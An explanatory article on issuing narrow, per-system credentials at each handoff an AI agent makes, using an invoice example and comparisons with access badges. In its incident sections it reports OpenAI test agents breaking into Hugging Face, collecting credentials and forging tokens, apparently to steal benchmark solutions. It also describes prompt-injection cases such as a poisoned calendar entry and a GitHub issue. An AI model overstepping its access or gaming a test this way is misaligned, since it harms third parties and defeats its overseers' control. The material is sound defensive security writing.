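# Limiting an AI agent's credentials at each handoff between systems

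## Credentials, permissions and handoffs in an agent's work

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out on other systems. It may search a mailbox, query a database, update a record or send a payment. Each system has its own rules about who may do what, so the agent needs permission in every system it uses. A single powerful login that works everywhere is quick to set up. A more careful approach is to issue a new, limited credential each time the work moves to another system, so that high privileges in one do not carry over to the next.

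### From a model's request to another system's decision

A language model produces only text, so to act it needs tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox" or "record an approval". Each tool has a name and a description of the inputs it takes. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the usual sequence. A developer gives the model a list of tools along with the user's request. When the model selects a tool, it outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software around the model, rather than the model itself, reads this request, runs the operation and returns the result. The model then either requests another tool or finishes.

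A model's output is a proposal, which takes effect only if the program that holds the credentials sends the request and the receiving system accepts it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) base their analysis on this division in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of 89 sources. They assume that a model is an unreliable judge of its own permissions, though not necessarily malicious, so its choice of a tool can inform an access decision but cannot replace one. Such decisions already arise in many places. The survey cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

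### Credentials and the terms around them

A credential is data, such as a password, that a system accepts as proof of who is asking or what they may do. A token is a credential, usually short-lived, that a program attaches to its requests. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who has a copy can use until they expire or their issuer cancels them.

Most of the agent protocols base their access rules on *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which explains why tokens replaced shared passwords. People who wanted an outside application to reach their data used to give it their password. The application then stored the password and had full access to the account. The owner could revoke that access only by changing the password, which cut off every other application too. OAuth adds a separate service, the authorization server, which issues tokens and decides what they permit.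 In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at the authorization server and approves the request, and the printing service receives a token for the photos without seeing her password.

Agents have revived the older habit of sharing logins. In *Back to the Future*, a post for the US standards agency NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo (2026) report that it has quickly become common for people to give their own logins to agents. This leaves gaps in accountability, because a system that sees only the person's login may be unable to tell the agent from the person. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it.

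A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it covers. For example, one token may allow its holder to read files and another to write them. A token's audience is the system for which it is valid, and any other system should reject it. Scope and audience are separate limits, so a token that allows only reading is still a risk if ten systems accept it.

A role is a named set of permissions attached to a job, such as invoice approver, rather than to a person. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, uses an airline as an example. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for the flights they handle. The airline withholds the list from reservation staff so that a request for it, such as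 one from the police, reaches the right level of management.

Permissions belong to a principal, which is a person, agent or service whose authority a system can recognise and limit. Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal the unit of accountability because the record of an action points to it. An agent system usually has several principals at once. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any helper agents and the tools the agents call.

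Two checks apply to a principal's request. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization determines what they may do. An agent can prove its identity and still have no right to delete a file. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, points out that authentication has two parts when an agent acts for someone. The receiving system needs to establish which software is calling and which person it is calling for. Someone must also have recorded what that person meant to delegate.

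A trust domain is the set of systems that accept credentials from the same issuer under the same administration. It often coincides with a company, but SPIFFE, an open standard for giving software services verifiable identities, also allows a trust domain for a single department or individual. SPIFFE advises operators to keep test and live systems in separate trust domains. A system can verify a credential from its own domain using keys it already trusts. Before it can verify one from another domain, the two sides must arrange keys it can trust. South judges that existing standards work well for agents inside a single trust domain but may fall short when the work crosses into another.

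### The protocols that connect agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an agent to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The agent's application acts as a client and reaches a tool through a program called an MCP server. In July 2026, the MCP maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main developer kits.

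Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for passing tasks between agents, including agents built by different companies. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents use to find it and send it work. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Google launched A2A in April 2025, the first stable version followed in March 2026, and the project joined the foundation that August.

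MCP and A2A are complementary, and an agent may receive a task over A2A and then reach the necessary database over MCP. MCP has a detailed specification for authorization over the web, while each A2A client obtains its credentials through an outside process and sends them in message headers, according to the A2A project's documentation.

### The invoice example

Dana's employer lets her read one mailbox and approve invoices up to €5,000. A supplier's invoice for €1,200 arrives in the mailbox, and Dana asks an AI assistant to have it paid. The assistant reads the invoice in the mail system and passes the job to a finance agent. The finance agent records the approval in the accounting system and then instructs an outside bank to make the payment.

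The assistant needs a token for the mailbox before it can start. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a close parallel, a desktop assistant that fetches a board document from a company file store over MCP. The same steps in Dana's case would run as follows:

1. The assistant sends its request to the mail system without a token. The mail system refuses, and its reply includes the address of a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts.
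2. The assistant directs Dana to one of those authorization servers, where she logs in and approves access to the mailbox.
3. The authorization server issues a token whose audience is the mail system.
4. The assistant repeats its request with the token attached. The mail system checks that the token is meant for it, that it has not expired and that its scope covers the request.

From there the work goes through three handoffs. A handoff passes work from one agent or system to another that makes its own access decisions. The chain begins with the mailbox token, and each handoff raises a new question for the receiving agent or system.

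| Handoff | What passes | What the receiving side must decide | Crosses a trust domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to finance agent | The invoice and the instruction to pay it | Whether this assistant may request a payment for Dana | No |
| Finance agent to accounting system | An approval for €1,200 | Whether this agent may record that approval on Dana's authority | No |
| Finance agent to bank | A payment order for €1,200 | Whether the company has authorised this payment | Yes |

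Only the call to the bank crosses into another trust domain, because the company runs the other systems itself and they all accept tokens from its authorization server. The bank has its own customers and its own token issuer, and it has no record of who Dana is. If the company rented its accounting system from a supplier that issued its own tokens, the finance agent's call to that system would also cross into another trust domain, even for the same invoice.

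### The practice and its four requirements

The practice requires the sender to obtain a new credential at every handoff. The credential must work only in the receiving system, permit only what the role and task of the next step require, carry no more authority than was behind the request, and have no effect until the receiving system has checked it.

1. The credential is valid in one system only. The finance agent's token for the accounting system is worthless at the bank, and the assistant's mailbox token is worthless at both.
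2. It fits the role and the task. For this job the finance agent acts as an invoice approver, so its token allows it to record one approval for €1,200. It does not allow the agent to open the payroll or change the supplier's account number.
3. It is no wider than the authority behind it. Dana's limit is €5,000, so an approval for €8,000 must fail when it comes from her, even if the finance agent handles such sums for her manager. Without this limit the finance agent could become a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for a party that lacks it.
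4. The receiving system checks it. The accounting system examines the token itself and does not rely on a check that the assistant or the mail system made earlier.

A credential can meet some of these requirements and fail the rest. A token that let the finance agent approve any invoice up to €5,000 would stay within Dana's authority but be far too broad for a job involving one invoice. A token with exactly the right scope gives little protection if the bank and the accounting system both accept it. Even carefully set limits have no effect in a system that doesn't check them.

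Current protocols cover the four unevenly. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (2026) strictly limits where a token works. A client must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must confirm that each token was meant for it and must not accept or pass on any other. Dissanayaka explains that a server that needs another service to finish the job has to obtain its own credential for that step. The specification only recommends limiting scope, with the wording that clients "should" request no more than their operations need. It also makes authorization as a whole optional, so a developer can build a conforming MCP server that checks no credentials.

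A2A specifies less. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open project for agent collaboration that Cisco started, quotes the current A2A draft on tasks that pause until someone grants permission. The draft leaves the resulting credential's scope, duration and cancellation to the agent's developer, the issuer or an extension of the protocol. Two companies can therefore both follow A2A but disagree about what such a credential allows.

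The four requirements go back to two of the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 for shared computers. Least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. The limits on system, task and inherited authority all apply this principle. The check at the receiving end comes from the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as lessons of experience, because nobody had a method for building a large system free of security flaws. They also warned that preventing every unauthorised use is a negative goal, and that it is hard to prove a system has achieved it.

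Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to agents by requiring a check on each tool call when it is made, even if the agent received a broad credential at the start of the session. This is harder than it was in 1975, when the systems under discussion could, at least in principle, mediate every access within one machine. In Dana's case, the checks are split among a mail system, a finance agent, an accounting system and a bank, and none of them has information about the whole job. The accounting system receives an approval for €1,200 but not the conversation in which Dana asked for it, so any details of her request that it needs must be in the credential or in a record it can consult.

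## The comparison with physical access badges

Large workplaces face a similar problem with people, who need to enter some rooms and not others. Their badge systems show why one credential shouldn't open everything. The comparison is imperfect, mostly because anyone can copy a token and because people can manipulate an agent in ways that a door reader cannot detect.

### How a badge system works

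The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), a design manual for military buildings, describes the usual parts of an access control system. A reader at each door takes a card, a PIN or a fingerprint. A local control panel checks it against a database of authorised people and unlocks the door if it finds a match. Security staff enrol people and set their permissions on a central server, which also logs every attempt to enter. The local panels can keep granting or refusing entry when their connection to the server fails.

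The database groups doors into zones and records which zones each person may enter. In a shared building, more than one organisation may run such a system. The Interagency Security Committee's *Facility Access Control* (2020), which covers civilian federal buildings in the US, explains that the owner typically controls the entrances, lifts and stairs, while each tenant usually controls the doors to its own offices.

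Visitors go through a separate procedure. STIG Viewer's *Visitor Control* (2026) reproduces a US defence checklist under which staff identify and register each visitor, issue a badge, provide an escort and keep visitor logs for at least 90 days. A visitor's badge normally expires when the visit is due to end. The Interagency Security Committee sets three levels of supervision, depending on the risk. A new employee whose card does not yet open their work area needs only minimal escorting. At the highest level, the escort stays within 10 feet of the visitor and keeps them under continuous visual and verbal control.

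Sites also have to prevent people from sharing a badge, as when an employee enters and then passes the card back to a friend to use at the same door. Anti-passback rules prevent this by requiring an exit between two entries, so each door needs a reader on both sides. A looser version refuses the same card for a fixed period after each entry, such as half an hour. Some systems only record the breach. In Verkada's product manual *Secure access control areas with anti-passback*, a second entry without an exit is a "double entrance violation", but under the "soft" setting the person keeps their normal access.

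### Stronger proof further in

US federal employees and long-term contractors carry a Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, a smart card that works across agencies. NIST's advice on using it at doors is Special Publication 800-116, in which Ferraiolo, Mehta and colleagues (2018), in *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access*, divide buildings into three kinds of area:

| Area | Who may usually enter | Kinds of proof required |
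|---|---|---|
| Controlled, such as the grounds of a headquarters | Anyone who belongs to the agency | 1 |
| Limited, such as one division's wing | Members of a group or holders of a role | 2 |
| Exclusion, such as a high-security laboratory | Individuals with personal authorisation | 3 |

The three kinds of proof are something a person has (the card), something they know (its PIN) and something they are (a fingerprint or iris). Checking the same card twice still provides only one kind of proof.

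Where one area lies inside another, the check at the inner door can rely on proof collected at the outer one. Someone who used a card at the gate may need only a fingerprint to enter the wing. Ferraiolo and colleagues allow this only if the site has good reason to believe that the same person passed both doors. A turnstile that admits one person at a time would provide that assurance, as would a record of who has recently entered. A federal agency that runs its own door system in a building shared with private tenants cannot rely on the lobby check in this way.

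A successful check at a card reader establishes only who the cardholder is. The facility then decides whether to open the door. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend storing permissions in the facility's own equipment, because permissions on the card would be hard to update or withdraw. A compatible card from an organisation outside the government likewise helps an agency verify its holder, but the Interagency Security Committee stresses that it guarantees no access of any kind.

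The federal scheme gives each person one card for many buildings, and NIST's guidelines count the smaller number of credentials as a benefit. The card alone opens nothing, since each building must also have authorised the holder or a group the holder belongs to. Many tokens carry their permissions with them, so a single token that every system accepted would be closer to a master key. The federal scheme therefore does not show that agents can do without new credentials. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends a division like the federal one, in which the agent keeps a stable identity with a human owner and receives narrow privileges only for the duration of a particular workflow.

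### Dana's invoice as a contractor's errand

Suppose the mail system, the finance department and the accounting system are three buildings on the company's site, and the bank is across town. One security office, representing the authorization server, runs the reception desks in all three buildings. Dana sends a contractor, representing the assistant, to get the €1,200 invoice paid.

At the mail building, the contractor shows identification and the receptionist phones Dana to confirm the errand. The receptionist then issues a badge that opens one mailroom for half an hour, and the contractor collects the invoice. That badge doesn't work in the finance building, so the contractor gets another one there, which gives access to a counter for requesting payments but not to the offices behind it.

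A second contractor, who plays the finance agent, takes the request to the accounting building. The desk confirms that Dana may approve invoices up to €5,000 and issues a badge that lets the contractor record one approval of €1,200 but does not open the payroll room. The bank does not recognise any of the company's badges, so its own staff check whether the company has authorised the payment. Anyone who stole the mailroom badge could enter one mailroom until the half hour ran out. With a master badge, the thief could also have changed the supplier's account number and approved the payment.

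| On the site | In software | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Door with a reader | System that checks requests | The accounting system |
| List of permitted zones | Scope | Record one approval, with no access to payroll |
| Visitor badge that expires | Short-lived token | The assistant's mailbox token |
| Escort | Human approval | Dana confirms the payment before it goes to the bank |
| Anti-passback rule | Token that works only once | The accounting system refuses a second approval with the same token |
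| Entry log | Record of requests | Which agent recorded the approval, and for whom |

Human approval is only loosely comparable to an escort. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands what the agent may do. An approval happens at one moment, whereas an escort watches throughout the visit. It is more like a guard phoning the host before opening a particular door.

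*Identity patterns for AI*, published by the identity software company ZITADEL, compares an agent to a new employee who needs a verified identity and a "badge". In this comparison, a tool's server checks only that the badge is valid, whoever holds it. This describes a bearer token well, but only the least strict doors in federal buildings work this way, where having a card is enough.

The blog post *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, on Unmitigated Risk, uses a related image from the film *Tron*, in which programs carry identity discs. The post proposes a fresh disc for every mission, with no permissions left over from the last. Mark Novak, a commenter on the post, points out that the service certifying so many short-lived identities would have to be fast and almost never fail. Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for each task in most cases, and favours time limits on the permissions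 instead. Dana's contractor follows Microsoft's approach, keeping the same identification all day and getting a new badge at each building. This is enough for the practice because none of its four requirements calls for a new identity.

### Where tokens and agents differ from badges and people

The owner of a stolen badge can notice that it is missing, but copying a token leaves the original in place. Thieves can copy some badges too. Older door systems rely on an identifying record that a PIV card releases to any reader, and Ferraiolo and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a concealed reader worked from at least 25 cm away. The federal standard now discourages relying on that record. Newer readers check that the card holds a secret key, which never leaves the card, so a copy of the record alone fails. A bearer token lacks this protection, but an issuer can instead bind a token to a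 key that the agent holds, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains.

Tokens can be copied, which makes it more important to restrict each one to a single system, since every copy has the same restriction. Anti-passback is harder to apply to tokens. It treats a second entry without an exit as suspicious because a person can be in only one building at a time. An agent may have good reason to send several requests at once, and its requests have no equivalent of an exit. A single-use rule suits a token for one approval if the accounting system records which tokens it has accepted, but a token for searching a mailbox usually has to work more than once.

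Expiry remains useful, but an agent can do far more than a visitor in the same time. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* notes that companies often review their employees' permissions once a quarter, while an agent should have access for one task and ideally "not one second longer". The sample policy from Unmitigated Risk gives an agent's identity a 30-minute lifetime, which would be short for a visitor's badge, but the same post points out that an agent can make hundreds of calls in seconds. At 100 calls every ten seconds, it could make 18,000 in that time. A short-lived credential therefore also needs a narrow scope and sometimes a limit on the number of uses.

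People can be tricked into handing over a card, but a PIN limits what the thief can do with it. An attacker who manipulates an agent doesn't need to steal its credential. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them using its own valid token. Unmitigated Risk describes a demonstration in which researchers at Tel Aviv University hid instructions in a calendar entry. Google's Gemini assistant read the entry while summarising the user's schedule, and turned on smart-home devices when the user later thanked it.

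Stronger identification would not have stopped this, because the request came from the right agent with the right credential. Narrow permissions still help. If the supplier's invoice contained hidden instructions to open the payroll, a token for recording one approval would not let the agent do so. Human approval also helps, as long as the agent cannot switch it off. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) criticises current practice for protecting broad credentials with controls that an agent "can be talked out of". This is like letting site visitors dismiss their own escorts.

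Badge readers also have little control over what people do once inside. After the contractor enters the finance office, the site has to rely on escorts, cameras and locked cabinets. Software can be stricter because each operation can arrive as a separate request. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control*, a post by another identity company, uses the same image to call for checks when an action happens, "not just at the door". Such checks are necessary because one system may offer operations with very different consequences. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a document that an agent may read but not send. Many scopes are too coarse to make such distinctions. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "email.send" specifies neither the recipient nor the task. Even precise checks on single operations can miss harm caused by a combination of permitted ones.

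The federal rule about nested areas also has to be applied carefully, because Dana's bank and the accounting system are separate systems, not one area inside another. A successful check at the mail system is no reason for the accounting system to relax its own check on the finance agent. Within a single system, it makes sense to require stronger proof for riskier acts. The accounting system might accept an ordinary token for a €1,200 approval but require Dana to log in again before anyone changes a supplier's bank details.

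Badges and tokens can both keep working after their issuer cancels them. A facility that stores card status locally will admit the holder of a revoked card until the next update. Ferraiolo and colleagues want these updates at least every 24 hours. Some tokens keep working until they expire, even if they have been cancelled. Tokens are also harder to recall than badges, because a guard can take a badge back but nobody can collect every copy of a token. NIST's reason for keeping permissions off the card therefore applies to tokens too. If Dana's employer lowers her limit from €5,000 to €1,000 after the finance agent has received its token, the token will still permit the €1,200 approval. To block that approval, the accounting system has to look up her current limit when the request arrives.

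## How access in one system becomes access in the next

Privilege carries over when an agent's access to one system also gives it access to another, though nobody decided that it should. For example, Dana's assistant might be able to open payroll records because its mailbox login also works there. An agent can cause this by forwarding a token, sharing an account with other agents or impersonating its user. It also happens when a system trusts any request from a neighbouring system.

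### Four forms of carry-over

An agent that receives a token can forward it instead of obtaining one of its own. Dana's assistant might pass its mailbox token to the finance agent, which then presents it to the accounting system. This works only if the accounting system ignores the token's audience, or if the issuer made the token valid for both systems. Forwarding saves a request to the authorization server, but it leaves a working copy of the token with every agent and system that handled it. *What is the confused deputy problem?*, a glossary entry from the security vendor Identra, dates the Model Context Protocol's ban on this practice to June 2025.

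Sharing a service account, an account for software rather than a person, has a similar effect. A company might create one account with access to mail, accounting and the bank, and give its password to every agent. Each agent then has all the permissions that any of them needs, so an agent that only sorts mail could approve invoices. Dana's €5,000 limit also no longer applies, because the accounting system checks only the service account's limit, which has to be high enough for the most senior employee the agents work for.

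An agent that impersonates Dana uses her password or a token that names only her, whereas a delegated credential would also name the agent. The impersonating agent can do anything she can do in every system that accepts her login, even if its job involves a single invoice. The identity company Okta warns that some software that stores users' credentials for agents has a related weakness, because it lets the agent specify the user with a plain identifier. If a bug or prompt injection changed the identifier from Dana's to her manager's, the agent would get her manager's credentials.

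Privilege can carry over without a credential being passed on, if a system acts on any request from another system it trusts. Okta describes a demonstration by the security research group Unit 42, in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent was malicious and hid an instruction in its reply, and the assistant bought ten shares. The user saw only the news summary. Okta also cites an October 2025 finding by the security company AppOmni that agents with few privileges in ServiceNow's Now Assist could enlist more privileged agents and use them to extract data. In both cases the agent that acted had permission to do so, but nothing checked whether the requester was entitled to make the request.

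### The confused deputy

The systems designer Norm Hardy named this problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. He tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file called STAT in the same directory, so staff gave it permission to write to files in SYSX.

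The directory also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The code that wrote the output was correct at first, but in Hardy's view it became wrong when staff gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on, the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources". It was supposed to use the user's authority for debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply to a given file.

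Hardy describes several failed repairs. The compiler could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users had good reason to write there. It could keep a list of sensitive files, but someone would have to update the list whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. This would have stopped the overwriting of BILL, but other programs turned out to need more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

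Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give their holder permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would have a separate one for STAT. A user with no right to write to BILL could not hand over a capability for it.

The finance agent in Dana's company is in the compiler's position. Suppose its own account in the accounting system can approve up to €50,000 because the agent also works for Dana's manager. Dana misreads the amount on an €8,000 invoice and forwards it to the agent, which submits the approval from its own account. The accounting system correctly finds that this account may approve €8,000 and lets the approval through, but it has checked the finance agent's authority instead of Dana's.

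The company could instruct the finance agent to compare each amount with the requester's limit. This resembles making the compiler check file names, and it also relies on a model that hidden text can mislead. A credential issued for Dana's request is closer to Hardy's capability, because it identifies the invoice and lets the agent approve it within her limit. It protects the company only if the finance agent cannot use its own €50,000 account instead.

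Language models make the problem harder because an agent reads Dana's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text, whereas the compiler received the name of the output file separately from the program it was translating. Identra cites a case from May 2025 in which a malicious entry in a public issue tracker on GitHub, a site for sharing code, led an agent to publish data from a private repository. The attacker did not need access to that repository because the agent had it.

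### The argument for new credentials

The argument for a new credential at every handoff has three premises:

1. An agent at any step may make a mistake or be misled.
2. Whoever controls an agent or its credential can use everything the credential permits.
3. A fault at one step can therefore reach every system that accepts a credential available at that step.

If all three are true, the company can contain a fault by making each credential valid in only one system and limiting its permissions to what the next step needs.

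Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its Claude models, provide evidence for the first premise. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance over 200 attempts was 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, so some test scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. Repeated attempts still helped the attacker considerably.

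Results for later models are better on some tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's defences, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 on coding tasks in June 2026, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result so far on an outside injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. However, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, September 2026), so current rates may be lower. Even at a rate of 0.41%, about four in every 1,000 attacks would succeed.

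An agent can also gain unauthorized access without an attacker directing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems while trying to complete tasks OpenAI had given them.

The second premise follows from what a credential contains. From a token that permits approvals up to €5,000, the accounting system cannot tell whether Dana wanted an approval or a hidden instruction caused it. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) gives the example of an agent that can send messages outside the company. An attacker can induce this agent to send out documents, which it could not do without a messaging tool, whatever text it read. The receiving system can still apply its own checks, as when a bank holds back an unusual payment, so the credential's permissions are an upper limit on the damage.

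Counting operations in the invoice example illustrates the third premise. Suppose the company gives every agent the same service account and has also registered that account with the bank. The table compares the operations the shared account allows with those Dana's request requires.

| System | Open to the shared account | Required for Dana's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Mail system | Search, read, send, delete | Search, read |
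| Finance agent | Request a payment, request a refund, cancel a request | Request a payment |
| Accounting system | Read an invoice, record an approval, add a supplier, change a supplier's account number, open the payroll | Record one approval |
| Bank | View the balance, send a payment, add a payee | Send one payment |
| Total | 15 | 5 |

With the shared account, a fault in either agent can reach all 15 operations. Separate credentials divide five operations between the agents. The assistant can search the mailbox, read it and request a payment, and the finance agent can record one approval and send one payment. A thief who copied the mailbox token could only search and read the mailbox.

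The totals understate the difference because the shared account also covers more data. If the company has 200 mailboxes, it can read all of them, while Dana's assistant can read only one. But separate credentials do not isolate the two agents completely. A misled assistant could still request the wrong payment, and the finance agent might make it if the amount were within Dana's €5,000 limit.

Muruaga proves a general version of this containment. In this model, authority passes along a chain that starts with a person and continues through one agent after another. Each agent's scope *S* is the overlap between the previous scope and the permissions of the agent's own role:

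*S*(agent *i*) = *S*(agent *i* − 1) ⊓ *S*(role of agent *i*)

Combining two scopes with ⊓ keeps only the resources, actions and classes of data found in both, along with every prohibition from either. If Dana may approve invoices up to €5,000 and the finance agent's role allows up to €50,000, the combined limit is €5,000. If the role also allows changing suppliers' account numbers but Dana may not change them, the combined scope doesn't include that permission.

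Muruaga also gives each chain a budget for the harm it can cause, and proves that the set of resources an agent can affect never grows from one step to the next. Each agent has to inherit the amount earlier agents have used, because otherwise an agent could pass work to a series of helpers, each with a fresh budget. The proof assumes that attackers cannot forge signatures or take over the service that sets the limits.

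### Would a more robust model be enough?

The expected loss from prompt injection is the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it can do. Better resistance in the model reduces the chance, and narrower credentials reduce the damage, so the two measures work together. Narrower credentials would seem unnecessary if the model resisted every injection.

Suppose an attack through the shared account could cost the company €500,000, while an attack through separate credentials could cost at most €5,000, Dana's limit. If 2.09% of attacks succeed, the expected loss per attack through the shared account is €10,450. Switching to a model with a 0.41% rate, about a fivefold improvement, reduces that to €2,050. Keeping the weaker model but separating the credentials reduces it a hundredfold, to about €105. The two rates come from coding tests and the €500,000 is invented, so only the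 rough comparison matters.

The objection also doesn't cover stolen credentials. A thief who copies a token can use it directly, so the model has no chance to refuse. This happened to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent, in August 2025.

Muruaga tested controls that work even if the model does nothing to stop an attack. The tests inserted the attacker's request directly into the agent's sequence of actions after its first legitimate step. In AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and attacks, the controls cut the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four areas tested. Narrower permissions were only part of the reason, because the system also blocks dangerous combinations of actions. The controls also lowered the agents' performance on legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 points in the other.

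### Would one well-limited credential be enough?

A company could instead give the assistant a single token at the start, limited to the five operations that Dana's invoice requires. This would be much safer than the shared account, which allows 15 operations. It would be enough for a short job in one system, because there would be no handoff.

A single token used across several systems has to include the permissions for every step. The assistant could use it to send a payment without involving the finance agent, and the finance agent could use it to search Dana's mailbox. If it is a bearer token, each system that receives it gets a copy it can use, so someone at the bank who obtained the token from a log could read Dana's mail.

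The right limits are also hard to know in advance. When Dana makes her request, the assistant has not yet read the invoice, so the authorization server cannot tie the token to one supplier and €1,200. It would probably have to allow any approval up to €5,000. Muruaga writes that, for agents in general, the sequence of actions emerges during the work and depends on what the agent reads. If the issuer creates the approval token after the assistant has read the invoice, it can make the token much narrower. The token can also expire within minutes, whereas a token for the whole job has to last until the bank has received the payment order.

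### The theft of Drift's tokens

Companies use Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to talk to potential customers on their websites. Many had given it OAuth tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, which stores records of customers and sales. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in Google's account of the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August 2025 to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

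The attacker also had tokens for Drift's email connection, and on 9 August used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say only accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift were at risk. The tokens could not open other accounts at the same company, so the limit on each credential contained the damage.

The Salesforce tokens appear to have met the first requirement, that a credential should work in only one system. The theft reached hundreds of companies because Drift held tokens for all of them, which restricting each token to one company's account could not prevent. Limiting each token to what the agent's task required would have helped more. The attacker could query user records, sales opportunities and support cases, and a chat agent that assesses potential customers seems unlikely to need bulk exports of all of these. Short-lived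 tokens would have helped only if the attacker could not renew them. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both the access tokens and the refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens.

The theft also showed a way to get from one system to another that none of the four requirements covers. Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, reports that the data taken from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare included 104 API tokens, which programs use to call its services. A key pasted into a support case still gives access to its own system, no matter how few permissions the token that exposed the case had.

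Kolhe, who leads Okta's AI agent products business, concludes that companies need a shared way to announce revoked credentials. Cloudflare was notified only on 23 August, three days after Drift's tokens were revoked. An earlier warning would have let it replace the exposed API tokens sooner, but would have done little about the original theft, because the attacker had been exporting data for at least ten days before the revocation.

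### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder collected credentials for the company's cloud services and clusters (groups of servers managed together), then moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

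Hugging Face followed this with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such tests.

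An internal connector had a single credential that several clusters accepted with the highest level of privilege. *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, trackr.live's analysis of the timeline, cites Hugging Face's finding that this gave the intruder administrator control of two clusters within one second. A separate credential for each cluster would have confined the intruder to one of them until it found another way into the others. Narrower permissions would also have reduced the damage within that cluster.

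The intruder also obtained a private signing key that Hugging Face used to create identity tokens, so it could forge tokens that Hugging Face's services accepted as genuine. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Restricting each token to one system gives little protection, as trackr.live explains, because the holder of the key can create a new token for any system that trusts the key. Short token lifetimes don't help much either, because the key works until each system stops accepting it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials. Both would have limited the connector, but the signing key needed separate protection. Muruaga's containment proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures, so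 it does not apply once an attacker has such a key.

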